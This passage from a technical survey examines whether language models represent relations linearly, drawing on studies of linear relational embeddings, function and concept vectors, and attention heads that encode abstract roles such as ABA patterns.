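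$F$ is not linear, but any smooth function looks nearly straight close to a given point. Near 3, for instance, the function $s^2$ is close to the line $9 + 6(s - 3)$. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, though by 5 the line gives 21 and the true value is 25. For vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, whose entries state how fast each number in the output changes with each number in the input. Near an example subject $s_0$,

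$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0) - Js_0\big)$$

This is already a matrix plus an offset. Hernandez and colleagues computed both at eight examples of a relation and averaged them to get $W$ and $b$, without training anything. The slopes came out too shallow. In four relations that they checked, moving from one subject to another changed the output about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. They therefore multiplied $W$ by a constant, $\beta$, which was 2.25 for the model GPT-J:

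$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

They tested 47 relations with over 10,000 pairs, including facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes such as the gender associated with a job. They kept only pairs the model got right. They then measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matched the first token of the model's own prediction. Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 59%, compared with 43% with $\beta$ at 1 and 17% with $\beta$ at 0, where the map's output is the same for every subject. Almost half of the relations scored above 60%.

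| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 15% | 25% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The worst failures involved names. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried scored above 6% on that relation. They suggest the model can't encode so many possible names linearly at a single layer. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pokémon evolutions have fewer possible answers than comparatives but scored far lower.

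Counting only the first token also inflates some scores. The 69 universities in the data have only 37 different first tokens, because many names begin with "University". Many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective, so a map that copied "bright" could be marked correct for "brightest".

The last column of the table comes from running the maps backwards. If $W$ turns subjects into objects, its inverse should show how to change a subject so that the model gives another object. To make GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", the researchers added

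$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to his activation, where $o'$ is the output activation for a guitarist. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would magnify noise. On average 81% of these edits succeeded, and for the relations that the researchers plotted layer by layer, they worked about as well as pasting in the guitarist's own activation. The information that $W$ reads therefore has a causal role. But the edit changes what the model has stored about Miles Davis and leaves "plays" alone, so it is better evidence for a concept like "guitarist" than for a concept of the relation.

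### Which relations are linear?

Xia and Kalita tested how well the matrix performs without the rest of the map, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness in GPT-J and the full map reached 95%. On the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%.

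The contrast held in other languages. In Llama-7B, across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% on plurals, compared with 68% for the full map. On the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, adding the offset to the subject without the matrix scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. Xia and Kalita conclude that models use multiplication for some relations and addition for others. Another possible explanation is that the offset for colours favours a few common colours, whatever the subject. Xia and Kalita did not test whether editing activations with these maps changes the model's answers.

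Another approach puts both words through a matrix. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if there are matrices $L$ and $R$ such that

$$L e_1 + R e_2 = 0$$

for every related pair of word vectors and for no unrelated pair. They extended the same 40 relations to at least 100 pairs each and measured how far each was from meeting this condition in GloVe word vectors and two neural language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was 0 in all three for the 20 relations between word forms. It averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, such as country and language, and 0.81 to 0.92 for relations between meanings, such as part and whole.

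These results may reveal more about the relations than about the models. Suppose that the data list bananas as green and yellow but grass only as green. Writing each pair as one long vector,

$$(\text{grass}, \text{yellow}) = (\text{grass}, \text{green}) + (\text{banana}, \text{yellow}) - (\text{banana}, \text{green})$$

Any matrices that give zero for the three related pairs on the right also give zero for the unrelated pair on the left. A perfect fit is therefore impossible whichever model supplies the vectors, which may be why three such different models have similar errors. The errors of zero are no more informative. The ten relations that form new words, such as "teach" and "teacher", had between 101 and 202 related pairs each, and two GloVe vectors joined together have 600 numbers. With so few pairs for that many dimensions, an exact solution exists for almost any one-to-one pairing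 of words, including a random one. The paper reports no test on held-out or shuffled pairs that could rule out this explanation for the zero errors.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, avoided both the Jacobian and word pairs. They gave a model a sentence, asked a question such as "What is its tense?", and recorded the probability $p$ that the model assigned to each permitted answer. They then trained a linear probe to reproduce these probabilities from the model's activation for the sentence alone, without the question. The score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and the probe's, $\hat{p}$, which is 0 when the two are identical:

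$$d_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\hat{p}(y)}$$

On test sentences, the divergence for tense was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. For the language of a sentence, the probe matched Llama's top answers with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect) and Gemma's with 0.62. The researchers also tested linear relational embeddings, which came close to the probe only on whether a statement was true. A failed Jacobian map is therefore weak evidence that a relation isn't linear.

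The probe also predicted the model's wrong answers, so it captures what the model is inclined to answer, whether or not that is correct. Llama was slightly worse at telling opinions from facts than a guesser who always chose the most common label, yet the probe matched Llama's answers with an F1 score of 0.88. Because each question had a short, fixed list of answers, "the tense of" is hardly a relation between two concepts here, and the test is a linear probe for a property of the sentence.

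### One operator, several relations

If a map represents a particular relation, it should fail on a different one. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map, or operator, to the subjects of every other relation and scoring the results against the correct answers. On the original 47 relations, which have little in common, most maps worked best on their own relation. Some also worked well on other relations, with several scores above 0.7.

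The researchers then built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The operators fell into blocks whose members could largely replace one another, and scores between blocks with no shared property were zero. One block included the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a language. Christ and colleagues conclude that the operators mostly extract properties, so there is one operator for "country of X" and no separate one for "the country this landmark is in". The block structure also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

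The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. The matrix that took Paris to France kept the second number and erased the first. If the vectors for the Eiffel Tower and ratatouille also store the country in their second number, the same matrix takes both to France, even though a tower and a dish are related to a country in different ways.

Some blocks are more convincing than others. Operators for the gender associated with jobs, degrees and character traits scored about 0.65 when swapped for one another, but guessing would score around 0.5 because there are only two possible answers. The operator for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, most likely because "bright" and "brightest" start with the same letter. However, the blocks sometimes differed from what the researchers expected. The relations they had grouped under age had nothing in common, and the gender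 relations split into separate blocks for roles and names.

Colours allow a more direct test, because one subject can have two of them. A watermelon is green outside and red inside. An operator specific to inside colours should do worse on outside colours, but Christ and colleagues found that the inside-colour and outside-colour operators each did about as well on the other relation as on their own. This supports the property reading only weakly, because both operators scored around 0.3 and many fruits are the same colour throughout.

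Antonyms are harder to explain this way. Operators built on adjectives, nouns and other kinds of words formed a block, but "cold", "exit" and "slowly" don't share a property as French landmarks do. An operator that works on both hot/cold and entrance/exit would be transferring something closer to the relation itself. To show that this relation is "opposite of" and not a simpler rule, such as "give a closely related word", researchers would have to test the operator on synonyms.

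#### Compressing the operators

If many relations use the same properties, it should be possible to store their operators together in much less space. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them hold about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them all with a tensor network, a set of small arrays multiplied together. In the simpler of their two designs, one array shrinks the subject vector, another shrinks a vector for the relation, a central block $T$ combines the two, and a last array expands the result to full size:

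$$W_R = P_{\text{out}} \Big( \sum_k a_k(R)\, T_k \Big) P_{\text{in}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$, $P_{\text{out}}$ and the small matrices $T_k$, which are slices of the central block, are the same for every relation. Only the weights $a_k$ depend on the relation $R$, so each relation is a weighted mix of the same small matrices. In one of the settings in the researchers' search, there are eight of these matrices, each 100 by 100, and the whole network has 931,968 parameters, about 850 times fewer than the separate matrices.

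Networks with under a million parameters gave more correct answers than the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. That comparison favours the networks, because the researchers trained them on the correct answers, whereas each Jacobian map came from eight examples. On pairs left out of training, the networks averaged 0.42 on the larger set of relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. The operators clearly have a lot in common, but being able to compress them doesn't show that the model itself stores them as recipes.

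A stronger test is whether the network can produce an operator for a relation it never saw in training. With ordinary relations, it succeeded only when the new relation was so close to a known one that their operators were interchangeable, which means it had only found the right property. For arithmetic, the researchers used 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", trained on three quarters of them, and got 96% of answers right on the rest. The vectors for these relations must contain usable information about which number to add or subtract, because replacing them with random ones drastically reduced accuracy on new pairs. So relations can be organized systematically enough to derive a new one from the others, at least when they differ only by a number. However, the tensor network may have learned some of the arithmetic itself, as an overly flexible probe can.

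### What the subject already contains

If maps extract properties, we should be able to predict which relations have a good map without looking at the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) did this for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. They put subjects into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used the average Jacobian to read out what the model was ready to write about each one. They then scored the readout by how highly it ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as a country's capital. Although the readout used no examples of the relation, this score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear relational embeddings. The correlation was 0.78 after they controlled for how common the answers are and how many subjects share an answer.

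This may explain the link that *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports between the linearity of factual relations and how often their two terms occur together. Training on text that often mentions France and Paris together could add information about Paris to the model's representation of France, and a map could then extract it.

Rohweder and colleagues also found exceptions. Maps from a name to a gender worked better than the readout predicted, because there are only two possible answers, while maps to parents and chief executives worked worse. So the relation still matters, though perhaps only because it determines the number of possible answers.

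Hernandez and colleagues' own results also suggest that the subject's activation already contains the information, even when the model gives a wrong answer. Their maps worked about as well on activations from prompts that contained only the subject, with no hint of which relation the researchers would ask about. They also tried prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking GPT-J to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the activation for the subject, such as "England", gave it 54% of the time.

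Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the maps and applied the inverse, $W^{\dagger}$, to object activations such as "France" to get a direction for "located in France" among the subjects. In Llama 2 7B, these directions classified subjects with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier, and edits using them succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 69%. Each direction represents a relation together with one object, so "located in France" and "located in China" have separate directions, and none represents "located in" alone. Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each property would have had only one subject.

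But a map's output also depends on the relation itself. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains the star Bolo-03459. The models can't have stored a constellation for an invented star, yet one reply was "Scorpius". Across 15 relations, the more linear the relation was, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation leads the model to the right kind of answer, here a constellation, even when it has no fact to retrieve. If so, the model needs the subject only to choose a particular answer of the type set by the relation. However, the evidence is correlational, and some relations may just have more obvious guesses than others.

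### Is a successful map evidence for a meta-concept?

A successful map is, on its own, weak evidence that the model represents the relation. It shows that an observer can use one linear rule to read the answer from the representations of many subjects, and the edits show that the model uses some of that information. Both results could occur in a model that doesn't represent the relation.

Researchers compute $W$ and $b$, which are not activations of the model, from examples chosen to share a relation. To retrieve a capital rather than a currency, they pick the map for capitals. The model has to make that choice itself from the prompt, and the map doesn't describe how it does so. A representation of "capital of" would have to help the model choose which property to retrieve. Function vectors, which can make a model carry out a task on new items, are a better candidate for such a representation.

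Transfer between kinds of subject would be stronger evidence if the objects had no property in common. The antonym block comes closest. The arithmetic relations show that a model's vectors for relations can contain enough structure to identify a new relation. For most factual relations, the tests by Christ and colleagues favour the simpler explanation of a shared property.

We have little reason to expect a good map for "causes". Neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Christ and colleagues tested this relation, and it has the same many-to-many pattern as the colours of bananas and grass. Rain wets the ground and swells rivers, while a garden hose only wets the ground. A map that took "rain" to "wet" might only be extracting wetness from the concept "rain". A more demanding test would build a map from causes and effects in the weather and apply it to illnesses and machines, where the effects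 are of a different kind.

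## Is there a representation of the relation itself, apart from its examples?

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model has to infer the relation from two pairs and apply it to a new word. Since 2023, researchers have extracted vectors that carry such relations from one prompt to another. The model computes these vectors itself, unlike the maps of Hernandez and colleagues. However, the vectors that drive the answer vary with how the prompt presents the relation, and those that vary least seem to have little effect on the answer.

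### From examples to a function vector

The model predicts "dirty" at the last token, and attention heads have to bring the relation there. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for these heads.

1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task $t$, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token. This average is $\bar{a}^t$.
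2. They scrambled the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the pairs no longer showed a relation.
3. They ran the model on a scrambled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

4. They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks, chose the heads with the highest scores, and added up those heads' average outputs for one task:

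$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. In GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of the model's 448 heads. These heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ.

To transplant the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

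A function vector doesn't contain the answer. If adding a fixed vector $r$ were enough to turn any word into its opposite, then

$$\text{cold} = \text{hot} + r, \qquad \text{hot} = \text{cold} + r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 0$$

Yet one antonym vector works in both directions, so later layers must do more with it than simple addition. This fits the team's finding that the vectors had far less effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains.

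Favouring a certain vocabulary, such as French words for a translation task, is also not enough to make a function vector work. Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild function vectors using only the words they promote, and the rebuilt vectors did not work. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, converted similar vectors directly into words and got incoherent lists, even from vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time.

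Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing by a simpler method. They ended a list of examples with an irrelevant word, such as "plum", and saved the whole activation at the final arrow. They then pasted this vector over the corresponding activation in a prompt that contained a new word and no examples. The model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had with examples, while without the vector it reached only 10–20%. The vector also largely overrode examples of a different task. When the prompt's examples showed past tenses and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

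#### How the examples combine

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this for function vectors. They isolated the contribution of example $i$, $v_i$, by blocking the last token's attention to all the other examples, and then fitted

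$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the fitted and the real vectors was at least 0.925. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The fitted vectors also had most of the effect on the answer that the real vectors had.

The model gives the most weight to the examples that best identify the relation. The pair "sheep → sheep" fits both "plural of" and "copy the word", whereas "cat → cats" rules out copying. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when the examples could exchange information through attention.

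*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to find function-vector heads without the scrambled prompts that Todd and colleagues used. But function vectors do not work for every relation in every model. For "is a kind of", Nadaf's vectors succeeded 90% of the time in Gemma 2 9B but less than 9% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success yet in getting function vectors to work without examples in any Gemma 3 model.

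### Relations in fact recall

The prompt "The capital of France is" expresses the relation in words rather than through examples. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which the model gathers information about France at the word "France", attention carries the relation to later positions, and further attention retrieves the answer. If the relation reaches the last token before the subject does, the activation at that token should represent "capital of" without "France" at some layers.

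In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) looked for the layers that represent the relation in Mistral 7B, using prompts such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". They added noise to the words for either the subject or the relation, restored one clean activation at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. At the last token, restoring an activation in layers 0–3 had no effect. Restoring one in layers 4–15 typically helped only when the noise was on the relation, and restoring one in layers 16–31 helped in both cases.

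They then copied last-token activations from one prompt to another, for example from a question about the capital of France into a question about the currency of Japan. The model should then answer "Tokyo" if the activations represent only "capital of", but "Paris" if they also represent France. When the last copied layer was between 9 and 17, the model applied the copied relation to the new country 88.3% of the time and repeated the original answer 3.5% of the time. When the last copied layer was between 18 and 32, the figures were 3.3% and 94.1%. The other nine relations tested, including a food's colour and an athlete's sport, gave similar results. Copying also worked with prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,", though less well for relations like a company's chief executive.

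The prompts put the relation after the subject, so the relation might have reached the last token first only because its words were closer. When the researchers put the relation before the subject, the stages became less distinct. For past tenses and comparatives, the subject's effect appeared before the relation's.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the relation-first order in four models and eight kinds of prompt, including opposites, past tenses and sentences like "The capital of France is". The key control experiment copied the last-token activation from a question about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, the answer was "French" or its equivalent in 79–86% of cases, and "Japanese" or its equivalent in at most 11%. With a threshold of 40% successful transfers, the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 layers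 before the subject did. With a threshold of 50%, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order stayed the same. These figures are averages over six pairs of relations, so they don't establish that "opposite of" behaves like "capital of".

Models may work differently when the prompt supplies the facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that a question then moves the activation towards an "address" based on the order in which the prompt mentions the facts. If a text gives a town's population first and its mayor second, a question about the mayor may lead the model to "the second fact" rather than to "mayor of". A vector that seems to represent a relation in such a text could instead represent a fact's place in the order.

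### Does the representation survive a change of format?

Being able to move a relation to a new subject does not make it independent of the prompt's format. Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson of the University of Amsterdam examined format in two papers. In the earlier one, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, they wrote the condition for conceptual invariance as

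$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Here $x$ is an input that expresses a concept, $f$ is the network's representation of it, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes that should make no difference, such as a new language or type of question. No real network will satisfy this exactly, so the researchers measured how similar the representations were.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors reflected the format of the prompt more than the relation. Multiple-choice prompts about antonyms and about categories (as in table and furniture) had similar function vectors, and both differed sharply from those for open questions. The attention heads whose outputs make up the vectors were most sensitive to whether the model had to find the answer in the prompt or generate it.

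The researchers then used RSA to find heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the three best heads to get a concept vector. For "antonym" and "category", concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The vectors often represented the right concept even when the model's answer was wrong.

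The search failed for "previous" and "next". The researchers tested these concepts with familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and with rows of letters or words in which the answer was the item just before or after an asterisk. No head scored above 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the best head on the verbal concepts. The model still got 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions right, so it must have solved them some other way. It did badly on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", getting 35% right with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly shuffled one and none with a heavily shuffled one.

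The researchers conclude that the model lacks a general concept of "next", or represents it poorly, but their tasks may have combined two different relations. The model can recall the day after Monday from memory, while finding the item after an asterisk depends on positions in the prompt. Or the model may represent "next" nonlinearly, which the researchers acknowledge their method would miss. Since the model failed most puzzles even with the normal alphabet, the puzzle format was probably part of the difficulty.

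### Seven relations in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* extends the comparison to antonyms, synonyms, categories, translation, past tenses, plurals, and causes and effects. It uses 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, which are open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (French in the main tests), and multiple-choice questions in English.

The researchers gave every head two scores. One was its average causal effect on scrambled prompts, as in Todd and colleagues' method but computed over all the formats. The other was

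$$\text{RSA}(a) = \rho(S_a, D)$$

where $S_a$ contains the cosine similarities between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, $D$ contains 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for the rest, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. For prompt $i$, the two vectors are sums over the heads with the highest scores:

$$\text{FV}_i = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{FV}}} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{CV}_i = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{CV}}} a_i$$

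The formulas differ only in which heads they use, and they had few heads in common. None of the four models had a head in the top five for both scores. The top-20 lists for the two scores shared 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads in the four models.

The two kinds of vector also grouped the prompts differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Two function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation. They still retained some information about format, since those from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.55.

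The difference also appeared when the researchers steered with the vectors. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

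| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which are French opposites of "salé". The French function vector therefore encoded French as well as the relation. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start an answer like "(a)". With concept vectors, the model favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

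In an experiment reported in an appendix, concept vectors from English questions steered the model towards Spanish antonyms in a prompt that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations. This rules out the possibility that the concept vector simply means "English antonym". But the "salty" example is favourable, because it shows results at the layer where each vector worked best and the researchers had tuned the steering strength on antonyms. Concept vectors were generally more consistent across formats than function vectors, though their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors in the matching format.

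### How separate are the two kinds of head?

The evidence that the two kinds of head are separate is good for the few highest-scoring heads, but it is less certain that each kind performs only its own function.

The overlap grows when the comparison includes more heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads on each score have 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 70B, they have 6 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Heads with some causal effect are therefore more likely than others to represent the relation in a stable way.

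Two function vectors can also be nearly perpendicular and still have something in common. When the researchers patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open questions in English, the best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the gain was only 0.02. Nadaf also tested eight wordings for each relation and found that, once the relation was known, the cosine similarity between vectors barely predicted how well they transferred. But some of his wordings, such as "The opposite of X is", already name the relation, so his vectors may only have strengthened an existing instruction.

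The model may use concept heads even though their causal scores are low. The scores come from restoring one head at a time, which misses heads that have an effect only in combination. Concept heads might also identify the relation for function-vector heads that need further input to act on it.

### Detection or backup?

*Causality ≠ Invariance* offers two explanations. The first is that concept heads detect which relation the examples show, and function-vector heads carry it out. Earlier work had found a similar split between features that respond whenever a text mentions capital cities and features that become active just before the model names one. The second is that the concept heads are a backup circuit that does not interact with the function-vector heads. The researchers consider this plausible because the two sets of heads lie at similar depths and they found no effect from patching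 the concept heads. They also cite *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) as evidence that different ways of prompting lead to different causal representations of a task, so a model may have several mechanisms for one relation.

Concept vectors are poor at starting a task. In the earlier paper, antonym function vectors worked on prompts without examples about 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors worked 14% and 2% of the time. According to the researchers, a concept vector strengthens a relation that the prompt has already introduced. The "salty" prompt contained both antonyms and translations, so the vector only had to favour one of two tasks already in the prompt, and the prompt determined the language of the answer. A prompt with just the word "salty" contains no relation to strengthen. Function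 vectors can start the task because they also carry details such as the form of the answer, and those details make them depend on format.

This failure fits the detection explanation better than the backup explanation, since a backup that could replace the function-vector heads should be able to start the task without them. A more direct test would be to switch off the concept heads while the model reads a normal prompt. Accuracy should fall if these heads detect the relation for the function-vector heads, but if they are a backup, it should barely change until the function-vector heads are off too. Neither paper reports this experiment.

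### What about "causes"?

The 2026 paper includes "causes" among its seven relations but gives no separate numbers for it in the main text. The appendix plots steering results for each relation. The scores used to choose the heads combine all seven relations, so a head could score well even if it represented cause and effect badly.

The test of causation was also fairly easy. GPT-4o generated the pairs, such as "stumble: fall" and "storm: flood", with at most two words per term. In the multiple-choice version, the three wrong options were random effects of other causes. A model could choose "flood" for "storm" because the words often occur together, and a vector that meant "give something closely associated" might pass in every format. The synonym and antonym prompts partly check for this, since their answers are also associated words, but none of the seven relations is plain association.

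All the causal pairs also ran from cause to effect. A concept of "causes" should apply equally when the model is given the flood and asked what produced it, but a vector for the task "given a cause, name its effect" might not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Adding reversed pairs, and pairs such as "thunder" followed by "lightning" that go together without the first causing the second, would show whether the vector represents causation or something simpler.

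## How do models recognise the same pattern in different items?

The phrases "lamp river lamp" and "stone cloud stone" have no words in common, but both follow the pattern ABA, in which the first and third items are the same and the second is different. "Lamp river river" follows the pattern ABB. A model can memorize pairs of antonyms, or countries and their capitals, but this doesn't help with random words, so patterns like these test whether it can use the relations among the items. Researchers studying text and images have found that networks represent these relations and that the representations affect the answer, though most also contain some information about the particular items.

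### Three stages in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of a pattern, made from randomly chosen words, and the first two words of a third. For example, the correct completion of "lamp river lamp", "stone cloud stone", "fish door" is "fish". The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. The researchers proposed that it does so in three stages, each using different attention heads.

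1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last item of each complete example. They compare "lamp" with the items before it and produce a vector for its role, which is roughly "same as the first item".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They gather the roles from the examples and predict the role of the missing item.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the item with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

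The first stage is possible because an attention head computes where to take information from separately from what information to take. Its output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto e^{q_i \cdot k_j}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query $q_i$ at position $i$ matches the key $k_j$ at position $j$. The head passes on the value $v_j$. In a symbol abstraction head, according to the hypothesis, queries and keys encode the words, while values encode only an item's position within its example. For the second "lamp", the weight is then largest at the first "lamp", and the head outputs the value for "first position". It produces the same output for the second "stone".

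To test the hypothesis, the researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts like these, shown here with only one complete example:

| Pattern | Complete example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp | fish door | fish |
| ABB | river lamp lamp | door fish | fish |

The complete examples end in the same word in both prompts, and the right answer is also the same. Copying an activation that stands for "lamp", or for the answer "fish", from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. But an activation that stands for "same as the second item" should make the model answer "door", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching moved the model towards "door" in early layers at the last item of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The hypothesis puts the first two stages in these places.

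A second test used two ABA prompts with the unfinished examples "fish door" and "door fish", so the missing item had the same role in both prompts but was a different word. Here patching had its effect in later layers, as expected for retrieval. In each test, a fairly small number of heads accounted for most of the effect.

Other evidence supported the hypothesis. The heads attended to the positions it predicts, and more sharply in the second example than in the first. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all the heads to have the same effect. RSA showed that the outputs of the first two types of head grouped mainly by role, while those of retrieval heads grouped mainly by word. The role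 representations still contained some information about the word, so the roles were not completely abstract.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, scores for the two types correlated at 0.82. The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, was only 0.13. This suggests that a model might compute a function vector by predicting the next role from the roles in the examples. But Yang and colleagues measured both scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the result may not extend to relations like "opposite of". They also changed only the words in the prompts, not the format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that function vectors depend heavily on format, so a role that stays the same for new words could still change in a new format.

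### What makes a network learn roles?

Li and Webb (2026) report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that the training data matter more than the architecture. They trained small transformers, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters, from scratch on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished example. Three attention heads in an early layer developed the properties of symbol abstraction heads.

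To measure how far a model relied on roles, the researchers averaged the activation at the example's third token over many ABA prompts, giving $\bar{e}_A$, and over many ABB prompts, giving $\bar{e}_B$. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced that token's activation $z$ at every layer with

$$z - \bar{e}_A + \bar{e}_B$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer the other pattern requires. A high flip rate means that one vector can change the pattern for many different words.

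| What the researchers varied | Least diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |
| Share of tokens limited to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The models with only 200 training prompts failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The model with 100 tokens and two patterns answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of just 5%, so correct answers on new combinations of tokens are not enough to show that a model uses roles. The comparison between two and ten patterns is harder to interpret because the ten patterns were also longer (five tokens instead of three).

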